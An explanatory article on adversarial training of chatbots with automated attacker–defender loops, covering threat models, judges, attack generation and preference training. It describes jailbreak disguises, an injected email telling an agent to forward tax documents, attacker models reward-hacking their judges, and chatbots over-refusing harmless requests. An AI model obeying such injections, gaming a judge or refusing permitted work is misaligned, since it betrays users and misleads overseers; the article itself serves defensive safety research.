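# Training language models on attacks found by automated red-teaming

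## What an attacker–defender loop is and where it came from

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it on purpose to find out how it misbehaves. In automated red-teaming, another AI system does the attacking. In an attacker–defender loop, the developers also train the first system on what the attacks found, and then attack it again. For example, the developers might start from a seed prompt, a plain request that a chatbot should refuse, such as a request for a convincing phishing email. The chatbot, which is called the defender (many researchers say target or victim), refuses. A second language model, the attacker, rewrites the request as a scene from a novel about a con artist, and this time the defender writes the email. A judge, which can be a classifier, another language model or a short program, scores the attack as a success. The developers add the disguised request to the defender's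 training data, paired with a refusal, and train the defender on it. The defender now refuses the novel version too, so the attacker has to find another disguise.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and injections

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it no particular habit of refusing requests. Developers add that habit afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. In preference optimisation, each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a judge or another scorer gives each a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward responses more common. Refusal training is any of these methods with refusals of harmful requests as the desired responses.

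In practice, researchers combine these methods. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers to provoke chatbots built by the AI company Anthropic. At every turn, the workers saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained a preference model to predict those choices, then used reinforcement learning to train chatbots to give replies it would score well. Because "a model can simply be harmless by refusing to be helpful", they also trained the preference model on helpfulness. Another safeguard generated sixteen replies to each message and showed the worker only the two that the preference model rated least harmful. Chatbots with this safeguard were the hardest to provoke, and the researchers thought evasiveness might explain this. Every method here risks over-refusal, where a model refuses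 a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. For example, it might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process.

A jailbreak, such as the novel about the con artist, is an input that gets a model to give help that its training taught it to refuse. While informally testing their own models, Ganguli and colleagues found that a chatbot with refusal training would still produce offensive text if someone asked it to play a malevolent character. None of these "roleplay attacks" appeared in the 38,961 attacks that the crowdworkers had written, so even a large collection can miss a whole type of attack.

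Prompt injection is a different kind of failure, in which a model receives an instruction meant to override a higher authority. A deployed model should rank the developer's instructions above the user's and give no authority to text in a web page or an email. An injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it is in content that the model reads while working. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of an email that tells an AI agent to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger. The user asks only for a summary of unread mail, but the agent opens that email along with the others and, if it obeys, sends the documents. The injected instruction need not be harmful in itself. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a line telling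 any AI that reads it to persuade the user to exercise daily. A judge of injections therefore has to check whose instruction the model followed, because a judge that checks only for dangerous content will miss this case.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. Researchers calculate it either per attempt or per goal. If an attacker makes 100 attempts at each of ten goals and succeeds once per goal, the ASR is 1% per attempt but 100% per goal.

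### The min–max objective

The idea of training a model on its own worst inputs, known as adversarial training, is older than chatbots. Its standard formulation comes from image classification, where tiny changes to the pixels, invisible to a person, can make a network mistake one object for another. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated a goal that, for a training set of $n$ images, comes to

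$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th image and $y_i$ its correct label. The network's parameters are $\theta$, and the loss $L$ is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker adds a change $\delta_i$ to the pixels of each image, chosen from the set $\mathcal{S}$. In this work $\mathcal{S}$ allows every pixel to change by up to a fixed small amount. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that makes the loss on each image as large as possible. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses the parameters that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

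To approximate the inner part, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside $\mathcal{S}$, moved the pixels a little in the direction that increased the loss, moved the result back inside $\mathcal{S}$ if it had left, and repeated. They then trained the network on the altered images. Nobody can prove that such a search finds the worst case, so they restarted it 100,000 times on each of several example images. The searches ended at different points but with very similar losses, which is decent evidence that this kind of attack could not easily find anything much worse.

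If the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no allowed attack can fool the network. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, and training didn't fully achieve it even for changes inside. Against the strongest attacks tested, the trained networks kept an accuracy above 89% on handwritten digits, but only 46% on a standard set of small colour photographs.

### What changes with text

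Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) argued in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* that methods from image classification are hard to carry over to language because a small edit, such as adding "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but no range of small edits to a sentence is sure to leave the right response unchanged. People who attack chatbots also aren't limited to small edits, since they can write anything, at any length, over as many turns as they like. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) put no restriction on what their attackers could write. In a loop on text, then, $\mathcal{S}$ is something like all the text that anyone might send, and nobody can specify exactly what it includes.

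The rest of the formula changes too. In the image version, every input has a correct label $y$, but with a chatbot a judge has to decide whether anything went wrong in the reply, and judges make mistakes. The inner maximum also becomes the worst input that one particular attacker found. Mądry and colleagues could support their estimate of the maximum with 100,000 restarts that gave similar results. When an attacker that writes text stops succeeding, the defender may have become robust or the attacker may have stopped producing varied attacks, and the ASR falls in both cases.

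### Human attackers

The first loops for language used people as attackers. Dinan and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, took the phrase "build it, break it, fix it" from secure programming contests. Their defender was a classifier that labeled messages offensive or safe, first trained on Wikipedia comments. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would label safe. They could score up to five points, with two tries for each. After every 1,000 such messages, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data so far and had workers attack it. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

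The messages also changed. When the researchers asked workers for offensive messages with no classifier to beat, 18.2% contained profanity. By the third round of the loop only 1.2% did, and the workers were relying on negation and figures of speech. As a control, the researchers trained another classifier on an equal number of the ordinary messages. On the test messages from all three rounds, it scored 41.8 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed offences and false alarms, while the classifier from the loop scored 67.6. This is reasonable evidence for training on attacks over just collecting more data, though the loop classifier's score on the original Wikipedia test fell from 83.3 to 78.0. The researchers then let workers write their message as a reply within a conversation. Against the best classifier from the earlier rounds, the workers' average score went back up to 2.89,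 because a reply can be cruel in context even when none of its words are offensive.

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research aimed for a stricter standard, with settings in mind where a single failure could be catastrophic. As a stand-in, they chose a task in which a language model continues a story and a classifier must block any continuation that injures a character. They attacked the classifier in three rounds and trained it on the results each time. In the first round, contractors wrote examples unaided. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' successful attacks. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements.

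The researchers measured progress by how long contractors took to find a failure. Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes for the original classifier and 44 minutes for the final one (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes to 26. The classifier got no worse on ordinary stories, missing two of 2,447 injurious snippets both before and after. Time is a sensible measure because a fixed test set becomes less informative once the defender has trained on similar examples. Even so, someone with an hour could still expect to break the final classifier. These times are also specific to the contractors, who tended to find borderline cases. When the researchers used the same tool with different tricks, they found more blatant injuries.

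Ganguli and colleagues worked at a larger scale but ran the loop only once. They used attacks on one chatbot to train a preference model, used that model to train new chatbots, and had the crowdworkers attack those. Of the four kinds of chatbot they compared, only those trained with reinforcement learning became harder to provoke as the models grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. They also checked whether people agree on what a successful attack is. On a sample of 1,000 conversations, the attacker and three reviewers reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reducing the five-point scale to success or failure raised it only to 0.49. This uncertainty affects any ASR, including one from an automatic judge trained on human labels. The labour was also a problem. About 50 people wrote some 80% of the attacks, a few workers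 produced variations on a template, and the researchers described the approach as "expensive (and possibly slow)" to scale.

### A language model as attacker

Some months earlier, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had already used a language model instead of people to write the attacks. The defender was a chatbot based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters from the AI company DeepMind, and the attacker was Gopher with a different prompt. A smaller classifier, fine-tuned on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, judged the replies. The attacker generated half a million questions by continuing a list of questions to ask someone. The chatbot gave an offensive reply to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

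Perez and colleagues then tried to make the attacker more effective. Showing it earlier successes as examples raised the rate of offensive replies, and so did fine-tuning it on them. Reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward, raised the rate most, to over 40%. But 78% of the questions from that attacker contained the word "invisible", because it kept asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it. This loss of variety, called mode collapse, is a problem for anyone who wants to use the questions as training data, since a defender trained on them would presumably learn little about other attacks. The researchers had expected some loss of variety and included a penalty for drifting too far from the attacker's starting behaviour. With a stronger penalty, the success rate was lower, but the questions were about as varied and effective as a set written by paid human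 adversaries.

Their work stopped short of a loop because they did not retrain the chatbot. They proposed ways to do it, including training that lowers the probability of the bad replies, and training attacker and defender jointly, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake images while another learns to spot them. They acknowledged that an outsider needs only one attack that works, while the developers have to stop all of them. But the developers can look for attacks before outsiders do, with unlimited attempts and full access to the model. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to automate the attacker, by fine-tuning a language model for their story task, but reported that it did not work.

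*MART* (2023) repeated attack and retraining over several rounds, with a language model as the attacker. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained attack and defence at the same time. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it had shipped a browser agent trained against an automated attacker of OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes using such an attacker to train GPT‑5.6, a general production model.

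A team building an attacker–defender loop today must first decide which attacks it cares about and what will judge them. It then needs a source of attacks and a way to turn the successful ones into training data. Its budget may allow only one pass of fine-tuning. With a larger budget, it can alternate attacks and retraining in rounds, or train the attacker and defender together, using either one model for both roles or separate models. A company with a live product also has to fit the loop into its release schedule. Whichever design the team picks, it needs to test the defender on attacks that were not in the training data, and on many harmless requests to see which ones the defender now refuses.

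## Choosing the threat model and the judge

Before training, a team has to choose a threat model, which defines what the attacker may write, what it may see of the defender and what it has to achieve. The team then needs a judge that can apply the threat model to thousands of replies. Because the judge's verdicts become training data, its mistakes affect both the attacker and the defender.

### What the attacker may write and see

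The narrowest threat model for a chatbot lets the attacker write a single user message, as in the novel about the con artist. For an agent that reads email, the main danger is often a stranger who can put text where the agent will find it. The attacker then writes one tool result, the text that a tool such as an email search returns to the model, and cannot change the developer's instructions or the user's request. If the attacker could also edit the user's message, it could pose as the user and ask the defender to send the tax documents to a stranger. The defender would be right to send them, so training it to refuse would make it a worse assistant.

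A wider threat model lets the attacker hold a whole conversation, choosing each message after reading the last reply. People attack chatbots this way, and Dinan and colleagues found that crowdworkers did better against their classifier when they could write within a conversation. But each attack then requires several replies from the defender, and the developers have to work out which of those replies to correct in training.

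An outsider attacking a hosted chatbot sees only its replies. Someone with the model's weights can also calculate how changing a prompt would change the probability of a harmful answer. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 attack methods, some that use the weights and some that don't, on 33 models. Every method had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was weak against at least one method. Training a model against attackers who see only its replies may therefore not be enough if the developer plans to release its weights.

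### What counts as success

Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model does what the request asked or clearly tries to. Malicious code with bugs counts, and so does a harmful answer with warnings attached. A reply that only discusses the request does not count. They chose this standard to separate a model's safety training from its competence, since a model that tries to write malware and fails isn't safe.

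Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, count a jailbreak as successful only if it gets help that would be useful to the person asking. When they tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, the full replies were mostly empty or incoherent. In two further experiments, rewriting prompts with jailbreak methods made models less able to answer them.

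The stricter definition is better for estimating how dangerous a jailbreak is. The looser one is probably better for training a defender, because a botched attempt still means the model failed to refuse, and a more capable version might succeed.

### Seed prompts and valid attacks

An attacker with no particular goal can drift towards whatever works, as Perez and colleagues' attacker did with its questions about being invisible. Seed prompts give developers some control over this. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) starts from a one-line goal, such as getting a model to generate malware. A large language model then lists examples of the goal and ways to disguise a request. The researchers paired the examples with the disguises to make 36,220 training prompts for the attacker.

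Many published seed prompts are poor. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular collection, ask for bomb-making instructions. A prompt in another collection asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" without listing any. Souly and colleagues' own 313 prompts are distinct requests that leading commercial models refuse and that a person with internet access could answer within an hour. Mazeika and colleagues also removed requests that many people would make for good reasons, such as writing an encryption function, which could be used in security software as well as ransomware. Such a seed distorts the score in a benchmark, and in a training loop the developers would pair it with a refusal and train the defender to turn away legitimate users.

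Even with good harmful seeds, a defender that sees only harmful requests can get a perfect score by refusing everything. If the training data also includes harmless requests, but none that use role-play or hypothetical framing, those disguises become reliable signs of harm, and the defender may learn to refuse ordinary requests such as help with a crime novel. The remedy is to include harmless seeds, disguise some of them in the same ways, and train the defender to answer them all.

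Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, assembled a mix of this kind, although they used it to train a judge. Some of their harmless prompts only sound dangerous, and others discuss sensitive subjects safely. They also rewrote harmful and harmless prompts to disguise them, using tactics taken from real conversations with chatbots. The prompt-only items include 11,289 disguised harmful prompts and 11,411 disguised harmless ones.

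Rewriting can also change what a prompt asks for. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into an innocent question, a helpful answer is not a failure. The HarmBench judge avoids counting it as one by comparing the reply with the original harmful request. If the seed is harmless, developers also need to check the rewritten prompt, because a refusal is a mistake only if that prompt is still harmless. OpenAI also applies validity rules to GPT-Red's attacks.

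### Kinds of judge

One option is a safety classifier, which is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples. WildGuard classifies whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The refusal label matters for harmless seeds, because a judge that checks only for harm misses the problem when a chatbot refuses to explain how to stop a frozen process. Rao and colleagues compared judges using F1 on a set of replies to prompts that test for over-refusal. Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, scored 90.8 at spotting harmful replies but only 64.1 at spotting refusals when the researchers treated every safe reply as a refusal. WildGuard scored 94.7 on harmful replies and 92.8 on refusals.

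The HarmBench classifier instead decides whether a reply carries out one specified harmful request. On its developers' own validation set, it agreed with human labels 93% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4 with a judging prompt and 70% for a search for stock refusal phrases. Classifiers are weakest on kinds of harm missing from their training data. Padmakumar and colleagues note that most content-safety datasets contain few or no examples of malware or data theft, which matter a great deal for agents.

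Another option is to give a general language model a rubric, or list of scoring criteria. The rubric of Souly and colleagues asks whether the model refused, and how specific and how convincing the reply was. The last two ratings run from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

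Here, "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, as does a reply that agrees to help but offers only nonsense. On 1,361 replies, the average gap between this score and the median rating of five human labellers was 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.090 for the HarmBench classifier and 0.580 for phrase matching, which counts any reply without an explicit refusal as a success. AdvGame, a method for training separate attackers and defenders, uses a judge that compares two replies instead of scoring one.

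*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human-labelled replies, using the same language model for the five that needed one. On a set of 400 replies, the StrongREJECT rubric agreed with the human labels 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, reached 92.3%. The two judges that asked a language model for a single overall verdict did noticeably worse. These results favour detailed rubrics, although the 400 replies came from the same paper as JADES. JADES also came first on a second dataset from a different group.

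Programmatic checks are ordinary code, and they work well when success leaves a definite trace. For copyrighted text, HarmBench compares hashes (short fingerprints computed from the text) to see whether a reply contains the protected passage. For an email agent, a program can check whether a message went to the stranger's address. Such checks take little compute and are consistent, but they find only what the programmer anticipated. Padmakumar and colleagues used a malware check that looked for code in the reply. It missed code in languages such as PowerShell and could not tell malware from an ordinary script.

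The human labels used in these comparisons are also uncertain. The three annotators of WildGuard's test set reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.72 on whether a reply was a refusal, but only 0.50 on whether it was harmful.

### What a 95% accurate judge does to training

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attacks, of which 2% truly succeed. The judge catches 95% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures.

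| | Flagged as success | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True successes | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| True failures | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

The judge is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 attacks, so a validation study would report 95% accuracy. But only 190 of the 680 attacks that it flags, or 28%, are real. This share is called precision. If $p$ is the true success rate, $r$ the share of successes that the judge catches and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then

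$$\text{precision}=\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}$$

With the same judge, precision would be 93% at a true success rate of 40% and 9% at 0.5%, so the judge's success verdicts become less reliable as the defender improves. Because the judge flags 5% of failed attacks as successes, the measured ASR also can't fall below about 5%, however good the defender gets. Cutting that false-flag rate to 1% would raise precision from 28% to 66%, while catching every real success would raise it only to 29%.

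In reinforcement learning, the attacker in this example gets 680 rewards, 490 of them for attacks that failed. Random errors would mainly slow learning, because an attack that works would still earn a reward far more often than one that doesn't. But real judges make systematic errors. If a judge wrongly flags most replies that contain code, an attacker can earn a reward nearly every time by asking for code, and the judge's error rate rises above 5% as the attacker learns to do this.

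The developers train the defender by pairing all 680 flagged prompts with refusals. This changes little for prompts the defender had already refused, but for those it had answered harmlessly, it teaches the defender to refuse similar requests, which adds to over-refusal. Preference optimisation teaches this more directly, because it treats the harmless answer as the "worse" response. The ten missed successes never reach the training set, so the defender stays vulnerable to them.

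Mu found a milder version of this effect in real data. In a set of 330 replies that contained no outright refusals, people labeled 73 as successful jailbreaks. One judge agreed with people on 85.5% of the replies, but its precision was only 64.7%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 replies that one StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful, and tested four other judges on samples with equal numbers of truly harmful and harmless replies. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance. This is consistent with the accuracies near 90% reported elsewhere, because filtering had removed the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. Accuracy on flagged replies matters more than overall accuracy for a training loop, because the loop trains on flagged replies.

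### How an attacker exploits a judge

In early experiments by Padmakumar and colleagues, an attacker exploited its judge. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the attacker on one goal at a time, and a programmatic detector served as the judge and supplied the reward. For malware, the detector checked only whether the reply contained code. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script and mention security, which often produced harmless code and earned the full reward. When its instructions included an example attack, it sometimes repeated the example.

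They then trained an attacker on many goals at once. For each goal, a large language model wrote five yes/no questions, and a judge used them to decide whether the reply met the goal. The resulting attacks were more complex, with role-play and detailed instructions, and the researchers found no significant reward hacking. They credit the varied seeds and judging questions. Since they changed the number of goals, the seeds and the judge together, the experiment can't separate their effects. The result is still a good reason to avoid rewarding an attacker through one simple check.

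An attacker can also exploit a judge without learning anything, by making many attempts. One attack tested in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 small variations on a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply. With that many attempts, the judge is likely to flag at least one reply by mistake. In one comparison, this attack had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision on that attack.

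### Catching the judge's errors

Developers can filter out invalid attacks before they earn a reward. Padmakumar and colleagues gave the attacker −0.2 for output too badly formatted to extract an attack from, 0 for a valid attack that failed, and 1 for one that succeeded. A filter can also reject attacks that copy an example from the instructions or that no longer ask for what the seed asked for. The second check would have rejected the vague requests for a script.

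The judge that rewards the attacker also shouldn't be the only one that measures the result. HarmBench provides one classifier for developing attacks and defences and another for final testing. Padmakumar and colleagues used detectors to test their attacker on goals outside its training. Its average attack success rate was 29%, against 21% for the untrained model. On its training goals, judged by a larger model using the same kind of generated questions as in training, the rates were 85% and 34%. Part of the difference must come from the new goals, and the researchers also found that some detectors measured something slightly different from what the attacker had tried to elicit. The smaller gain is still the better guide to how useful the attacker would be on a new problem.

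The choice of judge can change which of two models looks more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak that a rule-based judge scored as working 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% and 36%. Adding more judges of the same type may not settle the disagreement, because panels of judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong. A second judge is therefore most useful if it works differently from the first.

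People still need to check a sample of the judge's decisions. In *RedDarwin* (2026), a study of automated jailbreaks, two annotators reviewed the same 100 replies and agreed with the language-model judge on 95% and 96% of them. The judge in the worked example would agree with reviewers about as often on a random sample, even though its precision is only 28%, so a sample of the flagged attacks is more informative. In a sample of 100 of the 680 flagged attacks, a reviewer would find about 28 real successes, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Multiplying the reported ASR of 6.8% by that precision gives 1.9%, close to the true 2%.

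Missed successes are harder to find this way. Only ten of the 9,320 unflagged attacks succeeded, so a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 90% of the time. To estimate how many successes the judge misses, developers can instead give it replies that people have already labelled as harmful and count how many it flags.

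## Producing attacks and fine-tuning on them once

In the simplest version of the loop, the developers collect attacks on a fixed defender, then retrain it once on those attacks. The attacker matters a great deal because no later round of training covers the kinds of attack that the collection missed.

The attacker that needs the least computing is a language model instructed to write attacks and given no feedback. Its prompts are varied, but few of them work. OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* reports that when such a model was given harmful goals to pursue against GPT-4 Turbo, about 1% of its prompts succeeded. Researchers have raised that rate in several ways, but these take more computing or make the prompts less varied or lower in quality.

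### Attacks written without testing the defender

One way to produce attacks is to borrow tactics from people who have already broken chatbots. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) started from two public logs of real conversations and kept about 16,850 prompts that a moderation tool had flagged and that drew a harmful reply from a lightly trained model. The researchers read about 200 of these by hand and found 35 tactics. GPT-4 then labelled the tactics in all the prompts, adding new ones as it found them. Merging duplicates left 5,688 distinct tactics, such as putting a content warning before the request or wrapping it in humour.

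To make an attack, the researchers picked a few tactics at random and asked an off-the-shelf model to rewrite a plain harmful request with them. Two small classifiers removed rewrites that had drifted from the request or become too mild. The researchers compared this method with PAIR, an attack in which a language model revises its prompt after seeing the defender's reply. Against Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, the two methods were about equally good at finding one attack that worked. Recombining tactics was better at finding several distinct attacks on the same request within 30 tries, which is the relevant comparison for training data. Averaged over targets of one to five attacks, recombining tactics succeeded 88% of the time and PAIR 60%.

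These attacks are easy to produce, and developers can reuse them on any defender because they don't depend on a particular model. But for the same reason, the method doesn't search for flaws that only one defender has. It recombines what people have already tried.

In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) used no seed prompts, arguing that rewritten seeds stay close to the originals in meaning. Instead, they gave the attacker a persona, such as an engineer who maintains satellite systems, and asked it to write a question from that person that might draw out risky information. Testing every draft on several models would be slow, so they trained a small model, the verifier, to predict how many of six open models a draft would break. The verifier gave a score of five or six to 373 of the 100,000 drafts written with personas, compared with 26 drafts written without them.

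Even with personas, more than 99% of the drafts were weak. Diao and colleagues sent weak drafts back to the attacker with an instruction to improve them. One pass of rewriting 50,000 drafts that scored zero produced 618 that scored five or six. Those rewrites drew a harmful reply from GPT-4o 61.5% of the time, against 6% for the drafts they came from, so higher verifier scores also went with more successful attacks on a much larger model that was not used to train the verifier. The attacker also had to be a model that would write attacks. Llama 3 8B, which has stronger safety training, produced no usable ones. OpenAI's researchers also started from an attacker without safety training, for the same reason.

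Some of these prompts may not deserve a refusal. In one published example, a dog owner asks which home remedies could replace antibiotics for the dog's infection, and the reply suggests remedies such as manuka honey and recommends seeing a vet. Training a model to refuse that question would teach it to over-refuse. Three human experts labelled 200 of the prompts and mostly agreed with the automatic judge, with an F1 of 83 out of 100, but they followed the judge's own guidelines.

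### Searching against the defender

A search can use the defender's replies to decide which attacks to keep. The simplest search keeps whatever works best, but it tends to end with many versions of the same attack. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by filling a grid whose rows are ten kinds of harm, such as fraud or self-harm, and whose columns are ten styles of attack, such as role play or slang. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

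At each step, the search picks a prompt from the grid and a different target cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the target cell's kind of harm, then again to fit its style. If the result shares too much wording with the original, the search discards it. Otherwise the defender answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the answer to the target cell's current prompt. The cell then holds whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer.

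The search moves prompts between cells because an attack that works for fraud often needs only small changes to work for hacking. In Samvelyan and colleagues' tests, versions of the search that started afresh each time or improved each cell separately did worse. Removing the check on wording raised the share of final prompts that succeeded from 92% to 99%, but made the prompts much more alike.

The judge's design also affected the search. In a variant where the classifier Llama Guard scored each answer, the search soon reached the maximum score and mostly stopped changing the grid. A judge that compares two answers has no such maximum. The variant's success rate was higher than the original's when Llama Guard measured it but lower when GPT-4 did, so the search had probably exploited Llama Guard.

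This method takes a lot of computing. A run of 2,000 steps needs 14,000 batches of model calls, or about 2,240 calls for each of the 100 final prompts at the usual batch size of 16. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes a successor that keeps many prompts in each cell. Against one small model, it collected 10,418 distinct prompts, compared with the 100 that the earlier method yields. But in both versions, the variety comes from the categories people chose for the grid, so a style that nobody listed has no column.

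### Training the attacker

Developers can train an attacker once and then generate as many attacks as they like, instead of running a new search for every prompt. In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a suffix, a short piece of text that follows a harmful request and makes the defender more likely to comply. Training alternates between searching for good suffixes and fine-tuning the attacker to produce them. The search builds a suffix for each request one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It samples candidate tokens from the attacker and favours those that make a compliant opening more probable while still reading like natural text. As the attacker improves, it proposes better candidates, which improves the search.

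Training the attacker against a seven-billion-parameter defender took about 16 hours on two GPUs. It could then generate a suffix in one or two seconds, whereas earlier methods ran a new optimisation for each request, which took 20 minutes or more. This speed makes it practical to try several suffixes per request. On unseen requests, the attacker succeeded against Vicuna-7B 33% of the time with one try and 88% with ten. Against Llama 2-chat 7B, which had stronger safety training, it succeeded only 8% of the time with ten tries, but this rose to 46% when the researchers first trained the attacker on suffixes they had found against a different model. The method needs the defender's token probabilities, which developers have for their own models. However, every attack has the same form, with text added after an undisguised request.

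Reinforcement learning lets the attacker choose any shape, but as Perez and colleagues found, it tends to settle on one. OpenAI's researchers dealt with this by dividing the job. A language model first writes many goals, each with its own yes/no test of success, such as whether the reply urges the user to exercise. The goals supply variety and don't need to work as attacks. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker to achieve them, with the reward

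$$R = R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{example}}\times R_{\text{variety}}\times R_{\text{length}}$$

$R_{\text{success}}$ comes from the goal's own test, and for harmful content the researchers average it with a general moderation score. $R_{\text{example}}$ is high if the attack resembles a sample attack for that goal, which stops the attacker from settling on the same prompt for every goal. $R_{\text{length}}$ discourages padding. $R_{\text{variety}}$ applies when the attacker makes several attempts in a row, and falls if the new attempt resembles any earlier one. To compute it, the researchers remove the part of each attack's numerical representation that reflects the goal, so the comparison is mostly about style. Multiplying the terms means a high score on one can't make up for a near-zero score on another.

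The researchers scored each method on variety, meaning how much its attacks differ from one another. The untrained attacker scored 0.24, but only 1% of its attacks worked. When the researchers rewarded only success, as Perez and colleagues had, 96% of attacks on GPT-4 Turbo worked, but variety fell to 0.02. With the full method, 79% worked and variety was 0.14. For indirect prompt injections, the full method raised success from 2% to 35%.

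Results varied a lot between runs, and the goals influenced the attacks less than intended. On harmful content, only 3% of the attacks from the full method passed their own goal's test, because the attacker had mostly learned to raise the moderation score and ignore the goal. Listing 5,000 harms as goals would therefore not ensure that the attacks covered them. The researchers trained only the attacker, so these experiments don't show how much a defender would learn from such attacks.

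### From an attack to a training example

Supervised fine-tuning needs a reply to imitate as well as an attack prompt, and for a harmful request that reply is usually a refusal. Paulus and colleagues used short stock refusals. Samvelyan and colleagues had a larger model, Llama 2-chat 70B, write refusals under instructions to be safe. WildTeaming used GPT-3.5 to write a detailed refusal to each plain harmful request, then attached the same refusal to the disguised versions of that request. This way, no model has to answer the disguised prompt, which might fool it, and the defender learns fairly directly that disguising a request should not change the reply.

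Many attacks call for a useful answer rather than a refusal. If a user asks for a summary of their inbox and one email contains an injected instruction to forward tax documents, the agent should ignore the instruction and write the summary. Refusing would let the attacker spoil the task. Disguised harmless requests also need an ordinary helpful answer, as do harmless questions that the judge wrongly flagged, if someone catches the mistake.

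Training can also use the bad reply. In preference optimisation, the defender's harmful reply becomes the rejected response and a refusal or safe answer becomes the preferred one. A loop produces the rejected half at no extra cost, because a successful attack comes with the reply that made it successful. The most common method for such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For one pair, its loss is

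$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the attack, $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. The defender in training gives the whole reply $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and a frozen copy made before training gives it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Each fraction is the factor by which training has changed a reply's probability. The bracket measures how far training has shifted the defender towards the preferred reply and away from the rejected one. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns that shift into a number between 0 and 1.

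At the start of training, the defender and the frozen copy are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. As the bracket grows, the loss approaches zero and the pair has less and less influence on the defender. The constant $\beta$ sets how far the bracket must grow before the loss becomes small. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls to 0.13 when the bracket reaches 20, while with $\beta=1$ a bracket of 2 is enough. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the defender closer to the frozen copy.

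A weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so the loss can fall because the rejected reply became less likely, even if the preferred one did not become more likely. The probability then goes to some reply outside the pair, which might be good or bad.

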